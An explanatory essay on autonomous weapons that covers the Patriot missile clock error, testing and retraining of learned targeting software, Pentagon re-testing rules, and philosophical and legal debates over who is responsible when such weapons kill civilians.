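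When the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be at the next look and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted time in tenths of a second, stored as a whole number, and the computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds.

Binary has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimal has none for one third. The digits go on forever, and the Patriot's registers could hold only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the computer was actually using

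0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰),

which is too small by about one part in a million. Over 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error grows to

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this would shift the range gate for a Scud. Its figures imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
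| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the Scud would be outside the range gate, and the system would lose it. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

Skeel was puzzled by this explanation because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the computer makes the same tiny proportional error in both times, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. He found that an earlier repair had stopped the errors from cancelling. Programmers had written a more accurate way to convert the clock time to help the Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them, so the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one. Skeel does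 not name his source for this, but it explains why the errors did not cancel, which GAO's report leaves unexplained. If he is right, the incomplete repair made an otherwise harmless error fatal.

### Who owned the delays

The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place and ran for days. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The office confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and said new software was coming. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

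American commanders in the field may have caused the earliest delay. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and they chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. They were expecting Scud attacks, so the worry was reasonable. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data revealed the fault. American recordings might have revealed it sooner.

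The project office was responsible for calculating how long a Patriot could run before it could no longer track a Scud, but nobody did the calculation. Its officials knew that tracking failed once the gate had shifted by 50%, and the Israeli data showed a 20% shift after 8 hours. Because the shift grew in proportion to running time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours. According to GAO, the officials did not work this out because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

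The same assumption explains why the officials' message didn't say how long a "very long" run was. They didn't think users needed to know. Crews could clear the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing this every eight hours would have taken less than five minutes a day. Since the battery had been running for over 100 hours, its last restart was no later than 21 February, the day of the message. If the message had given a number of hours, the crew might have restarted the system again.

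Responsibility for the ten days between the software's release and its arrival is less clear. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime, but GAO does not identify anyone whose job was to get the software to every battery by a certain date. Installing each new version also put a Patriot out of action for at least one to two hours, so local commanders had to accept a gap in their defences. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict.

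A restart would have let the battery track the Scud, but it might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The Army's project manager said Patriots had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind this assessment did not support it. If an army can't establish how often a weapon works, it will also find it hard to notice when the weapon develops a fault.

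### How many trials are enough

After the war, the project office ran an endurance test to see whether long run times caused other problems. A similar test before the war could have exposed the clock fault. But one test is not enough for a fault that appears only occasionally.

Let p be the probability that a corrected weapon fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

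(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A weapon that completes 300 trials without failing could still plausibly have a failure rate of 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 300 days at ten flights a day. If the weapon fails once, the test needs about 4,700 trials in total. A weapon that only just met this standard would still fail about ten times in 10,000 flights.

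Recorded images are much cheaper than flights, but they are often not independent. Suppose a drone takes 3,000 images by photographing 100 objects in each of 30 fields. If the background strongly affects the software, those images may be closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000 for predicting how it will perform in a new field. Thirty trials without a failure would only support an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate.

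The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the Army had tested the Patriot 3,000 times, for four hours each time, and restarted it between tests, the range gate would have shifted by only about 27 metres in each test, and the clock fault would never have caused a failure. The Army could have reported a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, yet the Patriot would still have lost every Scud after 20 hours of continuous running. Similarly, 3,000 clean drone flights in spring would be weak evidence of how the drone would behave in a field full of harvesters in August. An enemy makes this problem worse by looking for conditions that the trials left out.

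Changing the software weakens the evidence again, because the old trials tested a different version. Some of those trials may still be informative if the change was small and engineers understand it well. Engineers often lack that understanding when the software learns from examples.

UNIDIR noted in 2016 that Google's self-driving cars had driven more than two million kilometres on real roads, and that Google still wanted considerably more testing before production. Weapon developers cannot do comparable testing, because they cannot practise attacks among real farmers and enemy howitzers.

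### Repairing learned software

Auditors checked the Patriot correction themselves by examining the program and repeating the key calculations for longer running times. If the howitzer drone's neural network mistakes a harvester for a howitzer, there is no equivalent calculation to correct, because the mistake comes from a great many numerical parameters. Training adjusted these parameters together, and the network also uses them to recognise everything else.

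UNIDIR warned that even the people running neural networks did not fully understand what the networks had learned, and that nobody could formally prove how the networks would behave. It also questioned the common assumption that designers could keep a weapon safe by inspecting and changing its code. The tools for examining networks have improved since then, but engineers still usually correct a network by training it on more examples.

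In this case, they might add thousands of pictures of harvesters labelled as non-targets. The network could learn what distinguishes a harvester from a howitzer, or it could learn that objects in wheat fields are not targets. Suppose it flagged 80% of howitzers and 10% of harvesters before retraining, and 60% and 1% afterwards. The repair has worked, but the drone now misses twice as many howitzers. A commander who lowers the threshold to detect more howitzers may cause the drone to attack lorries. The technical officer would also have to recheck the approved range for the threshold.

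It may be better to leave the network alone at first and change the settings around it. The army could keep the drone away from farmland until the harvest is over, or add a hand-written check that blocks attacks on anything with a harvester's dimensions. Like restarting the Patriot every few hours, keeping the drone away from farms doesn't remove the fault, but it is quick, and the people using the weapon can understand it. According to UNIDIR, self-driving cars also combined learned software with hand-written rules and fail-safes. But UNIDIR warned that extra safeguards can cause accidents by making a system more complicated, as the Patriot's standby precaution did before the F/A-18 shootdown.

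Mixed software versions create another danger. Suppose the army has 1,000 drones and has updated 700 of them when the harvest begins. The other 300 look the same and still attack harvesters. They may be more dangerous than before the repair, because a commander who has heard that the fault is fixed may send them over farmland. If one of them hits a harvester and destroys itself, engineers may not be able to tell whether the repair failed or the drone never received it. As a precaution, the launch equipment could block any drone whose software version does not match the one approved for the mission.

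### The re-testing rule and the demand for speed

After an autonomous weapon passes its initial operational tests, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of any further changes to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The tests must also identify any new "operating states". The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which could presumably record whether a drone is searching, attacking or returning. Each new or revised state needs "appropriate and tailored" further testing, as directed by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

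The Congressional Research Service summarises the rule more strongly, saying that any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require the system to be tested and evaluated again. The difference matters for the retrained howitzer drone. Retraining could have changed what it attacks much more than adding a new state would. But because the drone still searches, matches and dives as before, its developers could argue that it has no new operating state and needs only a check of its safety features.

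Senior officials must also approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures are so different that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule may catch a major redesign, but a weapon could change greatly through many small updates, none of which seemed large enough to need approval.

Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, the directive also requires officials to verify that tests have shown people can reprogram it quickly enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour. The Dhahran case supports requiring both speed and thorough testing. Weeks of extra testing would have delayed the corrected software even further, but better testing of the earlier, incomplete repair might have caught the fault before the war.

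Developers are under more pressure to work quickly in Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their drones and jamming. They can't realistically fly 3,000 trials after every change, and by the time a weapon has passed them, it may face a different kind of jamming. But quick updates don't help if the developers never learn what went wrong, as may have happened after Zaporizhzhia.

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), issued by the Pentagon under its new secondary name, the Department of War, took effect on 8 September. It instructs programmes to treat testing and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates", and to automate tests as far as practical so that developers get results with every code change. It applies to software in service or under acquisition, including software embedded in equipment. It still requires operational testing, but instructs testers to accept automated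 test results and field data that reflect real use well enough.

Continuous testing could be very good at finding repairs that break something else. A computer could run the retrained network on 100,000 stored images overnight and report that the network no longer recognised howitzers in wheat. But stored images cover only conditions that somebody has already recorded, and tests based on field data need weapons that send data back. The drone that hit the harvester sent nothing, so continuous testing would work least well for the weapons whose faults are hardest to see.

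The instruction also covers code written by AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and that developers "remain fully accountable" for the code. Programmes must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The accountability rule gives AI-written code an owner, and the records would help investigators trace a fault. Human review is less useful for a retrained network than for code, because a reviewer can't learn much by reading the network's new parameters.

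### Failed boat tests and a smaller test office

In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents during US Navy tests of autonomous boats. In July, a boat stalled off California, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued.

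A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Other sources said the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment on the accidents.

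Tests are meant to find faults, and two accidents can't show how reliable the boats are. People were also present to see what happened in these tests, and the July crash was on video. But if the anonymous source is right, part of the problem lay in the connection between one company's software and another's system, where a supplier checking only its own product could easily miss a fault. Delay also makes repairs a bigger job, because BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month and every boat built before a correction would need to be updated.

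The Navy's difficulties may go beyond these boats. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had released an unclassified version of a 2025 report on the Navy's progress with robotic and autonomous systems.

Meanwhile, the office that directs re-testing has shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law and to cut civilian staff. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office had 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Posts in the unit for land warfare fell from 19 to 4, then rose to 5. (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut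 at nearly 100 posts, more than GAO's table shows the office had.)

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO says several factors contributed. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense reports that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result.

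Weapons on accelerated schedules may be especially likely to be overlooked. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to expand its oversight of programmes on one Pentagon fast track. Two years later, GAO was asking whether an explicit requirement was needed to ensure this oversight. It also asked whether the Pentagon needed its own store of digital test data instead of relying on one a contractor manages. Such data would help engineers compare a new failure with old trials.

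GAO does not link the cuts to a fault in any particular autonomous weapon, and the armed services must test their weapons even without oversight from the central office. But a service that wants the howitzer drone back in use has a reason to call a small test "appropriate and tailored". The central office, whose staff might disagree, now has about half as many civilian posts as before the cuts.

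## Whether automation can leave nobody responsible

Suppose the harvester's driver died when the howitzer drone struck, and a thorough investigation found that nobody had been careless. The engineers had trained the software properly, the testers had tested it, and the crew had loaded an approved threshold for approved farmland. Some philosophers think such a case leaves a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody is fairly responsible because nobody controlled or foresaw what the machine did. They see this as a reason not to use the weapon at all.

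### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is about learning machines in general. Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes this control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

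Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth by radio, with a 20-minute delay. It falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, who could hardly see or react. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself, learns from pictures which ground is easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command. The programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that neither person had enough control to deserve the blame.

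In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who could be charged for the aircraft's attack.

The designers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. It can also learn to make choices they never predicted, and Sparrow compares blaming the designers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft but did not control which target it chose. The aircraft made that choice, but Sparrow thinks that blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and that punishment requires real suffering.

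He believes that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He thinks it would be unjust for an army to punish the commander anyway.

### How much foresight blame requires

Sparrow's claim that the machine itself cannot be held responsible is the hardest of his claims to dispute, at least for now. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges it, but punishing a drone that destroyed itself in its attack seems unlikely to achieve anything.

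His claim about the designers is weaker. Matthias was especially worried about machines that keep learning while in use. The howitzer drone's software does not change between launch and impact, so its designers could at least have tested the version that flew. An army can keep such testing possible by not letting its weapons learn in service.

One of Matthias's own examples also suggests that designers are answerable for more than he thinks. A program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images almost never misses a cancer, but it raises more false alarms as a result. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms, because this was the best available choice and the limits were known. But the programmer deliberately chose that balance. A healthy patient who received a frightening diagnosis could reasonably ask who chose it and why, and the programmer would have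 a good answer. Whoever sets a weapon's threshold makes the same kind of choice and should be able to explain it too.

Whether the commander is responsible depends on what they knew. In the earlier example of a town, the strict threshold led to about 14 attacks, 10 of them mistaken. A commander who knew those figures would expect about ten mistaken attacks, without knowing which objects the weapon would wrongly attack. Matthias objects that statistics cannot settle responsibility, because they do not guarantee that a machine will work on any particular occasion. But people can be responsible for a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. For example, someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is responsible for the danger even though they don't know whom they will hit.

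Sparrow anticipates this reply. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and armies prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow finds this approach odd for a weapon meant to choose its targets well, and thinks it becomes unfair once the machine is "really choosing". That may be true of his imaginary aircraft, which has reasons of its own. But the howitzer drone only compares an image with a target profile, and Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons.

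A more serious problem is that the commander may have the wrong figures. Suppose the drones wrongly flagged 0.2% of other objects in trials, but 2% on unfamiliar ground. In the open-country example, that would mean about 20 mistaken attacks instead of 2. If the commander had reason to doubt the trial figure, he or she is responsible for relying on it. If the testers knew their trials had left out such ground and did not mention it, they are responsible. If nobody had reason to suspect a problem, the deaths were an accident.

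Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. The strength of his objection therefore depends largely on how often armies use weapons whose error rates are poorly known. That could be quite often if armies retrain the software in a hurry and then use it in new places.

Responsibility for a risk is also different from fault. If the figures were right and only 2 of 18 attacks were likely to be mistaken, launching may have been the right decision, but the commander would still have to explain it to the farmer's family.

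### Sharing the blame

The philosopher Kevin Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that killing in war was never one person's act. Soldiers kill for a political community, under commanders who decide whom to send and what to let them do. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman thinks Green's superiors were at fault for keeping him on duty, and would have been at fault even if he had never killed anyone.

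Commanders have the same duty to judge whether a weapon is fit for its task. The US Navy's Captor mine, introduced in the 1970s, launched a torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. The mine could not detect whether there was a war on, so the Navy was responsible for where and when it was laid. Schieman is inclined to blame commanders for what such weapons do, even if that seems unfair.

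That goes too far, because Green gave plenty of warning, while software that fails in unfamiliar conditions may give none until it kills somebody. Punishing a commander who had no warning would not make the next commander wiser. It might even make the army less safe, because the army could replace the captain instead of redesigning the weapon, which is much harder.

Shared responsibility can also leave everyone feeling innocent. The international lawyer Marta Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of air strikes, in which the analyst feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes the estimate was sound. Autonomous weapons add programmers, data labellers and testers, each of whom can blame someone else.

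Heller doubts that this objection is specific to autonomous weapons. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it generally commits no crime either, so the gap matters only if machines make it larger. If the drones kill fewer farmers than soldiers would, that matters more than having someone to blame. But Bo is right that the existing gap is a poor reason to accept a new one. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human and machine errors, because people's choices and the software shape each other.

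### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose another way to close the gap. Under "blank check" responsibility, a person of sufficiently high standing volunteers to accept responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because it is less unjust to blame people for a risk they freely agreed to bear.

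A signature does less for the farmer's family. A general who signed for 10,000 drones could apologize to them as the person responsible, but probably could not explain why this drone had a threshold of 0.90 on this farm. The signature would make the drones safer only if the general faced a real penalty and could demand more tests or stop the launch. If junior officers had to sign to keep their jobs, it would also be doubtful that they had volunteered.

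### Human decisions and machine records

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* attributes any gap in responsibility to institutions' choices or negligence, not to the technology itself. Decisions made under fire have always been hard to reconstruct, because people are afraid, rushed and remember poorly. Software can record what information it used and which options it rejected. The howitzer drone could record that the harvester scored 0.93 against a threshold of 0.90, while a frightened gunner might remember only that it looked like a howitzer.

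Relying on such records has two problems. An unsupervised drone usually destroys its record when it explodes. And even if the record survived, a score of 0.93 would not explain why the software mistook a harvester for a howitzer. Bo warns that opaque software may make it impossible to establish the cause of a strike in the way a criminal court requires.

Records of the configuration are more promising because the crew makes them before launch and can keep them on the ground. They can show who set the threshold, when, for which software version and on what evidence. They aren't enough to explain every strike, but they make it much harder for everyone to deny having made the choice.

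They could also give leaders false comfort. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and approval procedures let leaders feel that an attack was technically authorised and not really theirs. A neat file of approved settings could have the same effect if nobody had thought hard about those settings.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control, and an army can check both before the system kills anyone.

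The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One way to test this is to imagine how the system would respond if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

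Suppose refugees begin using a road inside the howitzer drone's box while it is searching. The commander would now want a much higher threshold, but the drone keeps using 0.90, so its behaviour no longer tracks the commander's reasons.

The person who sets the threshold can reduce this problem by choosing where the drone goes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could still be under control if it had a separate lane. The equivalent for the drone is a small area with no civilians in it and a search short enough that none are likely to enter.

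Tracking does not make a weapon's use right. If a commander knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon may track the commander's reasons perfectly, but the commander is still guilty.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can then be traced to an earlier decision. Drunk drivers, for example, may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but they are responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, the commander cannot stop the drone once it is flying but is responsible for having set its threshold and launched it.

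This condition can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the engineer knows the software's limits but assumes the commander will answer for any attack, while the commander accepts that duty but misreads the scores. Each has only half of the necessary understanding, so neither meets the condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can absorb everything they need to know about a weapon, from its accuracy to whether an enemy could tamper with its software. They argue that designers have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. The standard "in a position to understand" is still loose, because it might cover an officer who has a long manual but too little time to read it.

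### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines the opposite danger, that somebody takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft's design thus made the pilots' mistake harder to correct. Airbus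 knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original safety features, which might have braked in time. Yet the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. People in a crumple zone carry more of the blame than their share of control justifies, but they can still be partly at fault. The safety driver, for example, may have been watching a show on a phone.

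This does not happen after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer and its software. The operators could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident. An accident would fit that description if a video of a burning harvester spread online within hours.

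A rule that every weapon must have a named owner could easily create a crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for something they had little control over. Suppose 40 howitzer drones reach a captain at five in the morning for a launch at six, with the threshold already loaded. The captain has to sign for each drone, which leaves 90 seconds per drone, not enough time to check whether the harvest has begun.

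Even with a whole day, the captain might not know that engineers had retrained the software the night before, without telling anyone at the front, and that a threshold of 0.90 might now let through many more harvesters. Or the captain might know this but have no authority to raise the threshold or cancel the launch. After a mistaken strike, investigators would find the captain's name on the form and might look no further. In that case, the software would stay certified and the next captain would receive the same drones.

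### Four tests for a fair owner

These arguments point to four things an owner needs.

Nobody can properly answer for a risk they had no chance to understand. The owner of a threshold therefore needs to know roughly how often the weapon makes mistakes, which conditions the trials left out and who lives below, and needs time to think about all of this. An army could check this understanding by describing several situations before launch and asking the owner to predict what the weapon would do. The officer who set off the Patriot launch against the F/A-18 might well have failed such a test.

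An owner also needs the power to change what they own. If only the manufacturer can edit the target list, someone other than the captain must own it, so a single weapon may need several owners.

Some faults can't be fixed by changing the settings, so an owner also needs the power to refuse to launch. If the software cannot tell harvesters from howitzers, the only safe choice during the harvest may be to keep the drones on the ground. If refusing would end the captain's career, the captain has not freely accepted the risk of launching them.

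Finally, an owner needs to be exposed to consequences. Someone with knowledge and power but nothing to lose can gamble with other people's lives. The consequences should depend mainly on how well the owner decided, given what they could have known. Suppose two captains make the same careful choice and only one of their drones hits a harvester. Punishing only that captain would mean punishing them for bad luck. A careless captain should face consequences even when, by luck, nothing goes wrong.

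Sometimes nobody will pass all four tests, perhaps because nobody knows how the software performs on new terrain. If someone knows this and is free to refuse but orders the launch anyway, they are responsible for sending a weapon that had no fit owner. This largely closes the responsibility gap.

A careful owner may still launch a well-tested drone that kills a farmer for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. An army could likewise compensate the farmer's family, and the owner could still tell them who sent the drone over their farm and why.

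## Who answers in law, and what international talks would add

An army may compensate the farmer's family out of decency, but it can also choose not to. The law determines whether the army must pay and whether anyone could go to prison, and the answer differs for each person involved.

Suppose this time that the strike on the harvester is careless, not just unlucky. In August, a captain decides to send a howitzer drone over farmland with nobody watching it. A technical officer, under orders to find more targets, lowers the threshold from the approved 0.92 to 0.70. A patrol saw people harvesting wheat in the field that morning, but neither officer asks the patrol. An operator launches the drone as ordered, and it kills the harvester's driver.

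### The duty to check before attacking

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must call off the attack.

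The captain decided on the attack and could easily have asked the patrol, so the captain broke this rule. The technical officer probably broke it too, because the threshold largely determined what the drone would attack, and choosing it was part of planning. The operator may not have planned or decided anything.

The duty to call off an attack does little for the farmer, because nothing can become apparent to people who see nothing. An army that launches a drone without a link has to take nearly all its precautions before take-off, which is a good reason to expect more of them. (The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.)

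A strike that violates Article 57 is unlawful, but the violation alone does not make it a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, does not list failure to take precautions as a crime.

### Intent and the error rate

The Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under Article 30, people are normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, they must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read this phrase to require virtual certainty, so recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is not enough.

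The operator is not guilty because they thought the drone was targeting howitzers. The technical officer behaved worse, knowing that a lower threshold would produce more mistakes, but also wanted to hit howitzers. The officer was reckless, but on the judges' reading, recklessness is not enough to convict.

Error rates complicate this. In the earlier example of a town, the weapons made about 10 mistaken attacks on average, even with the strict threshold. If everything they wrongly attack is civilian and the mistakes are independent, the chance of no mistakes is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, so a commander who knew the figures would be virtually certain that some civilians would be hit. In open country, where the average was 2, the chance of no mistakes is e⁻², or about 14%, so the commander could honestly hope that no civilians would be hit.

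A commander could instead send one drone over the town on each of 14 days, expect about 10 mistakes in all, and never be virtually certain that any particular launch would cause one. The Statute does not settle whether a prosecutor may add the launches together. What the commander actually knew also matters, which gives commanders an unhealthy reason not to ask for the figures.

An older case suggests that knowing a weapon's limits can be enough for a conviction. In May 1995 the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić had cluster rockets fired at Zagreb. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that range and that he knew what they would do to a city, and it convicted him of attacking civilians. However, he had openly threatened Zagreb beforehand, and that tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for this crime. His situation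 was very different from that of a technical officer who overestimates a classifier.

National courts can apply lower standards. An American court martial, for example, can try a soldier for negligent homicide or dereliction of duty, and either would fit the technical officer better than a war crimes charge. But the officer's own army would have to be willing to hold a trial.

### A commander without a guilty subordinate

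Command responsibility seems the obvious way to hold the captain liable. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty, and it might well cover a captain who did not ask the patrol.

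But the captain can be liable only if someone under the captain's command committed a crime. The drone cannot commit one, because it cannot intend anything. The technical officer was reckless, but recklessness is not enough for the crime either. There is therefore no crime for which the captain's negligence could create liability. The result would be different if the technical officer had deliberately set the drone to attack farm machinery to starve a village, and the captain had ignored a warning about it.

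The law could treat the drone as a subordinate of the commander. That would give commanders a strong reason to learn how their weapons fail, but it would also make negligence about a machine a war crime, which is a severe charge for a commander who failed to ask about a weapon's flaws.

A second strike would be easier to prosecute, provided the captain had learned of the first mistake. A captain who knows that one drone has killed a farmer and launches ten more with the same settings over the same fields can hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger.

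### The developer and the company

Suppose the engineer who trained the classifier knew that it confused harvesters with howitzers. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is normally liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The engineer wanted to sell a working product, and nobody else committed a crime that the engineer could have helped with. If the engineer hid the fault from the army, a national court might convict them of fraud.

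The International Criminal Court could not try the company at all, because it can try only human beings. The family could sue the company, but the case would probably fail in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the deaths arose from combat. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that military contractors are generally not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

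Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable, and points out that they protect their commercial secrets from public scrutiny. The case for holding a company liable is strongest when only the company could have known about a fault. The case is weak for the technical officer's threshold of 0.70, which the company did not choose and may have advised against. A fair rule would have to distinguish faults in the product from bad settings, which requires records of both.

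### The state

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, at least in principle. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and if it violates the rules, it is liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. The captain's failure to ask the patrol would be enough, and the family would not have to show which officer made the mistake or that anyone intended it.

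The hard part is finding a court that can hear the claim. Courts in one country generally cannot hear claims against another country for what its armed forces did in war. The family's own government can take up the case, but the International Court of Justice can rule only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran brought a case against the United States there over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

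The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) analysed state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility together. It found that both still apply when an autonomous weapon is involved, but that tracing a violation to a person or a state may be difficult, partly because lawyers already disagree about what some of the rules require. SIPRI treats investigation as a separate problem. States must prosecute the most serious violations of the Geneva Conventions and stop the others, and they can do neither without finding out how a strike happened.

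### Whether existing law is enough

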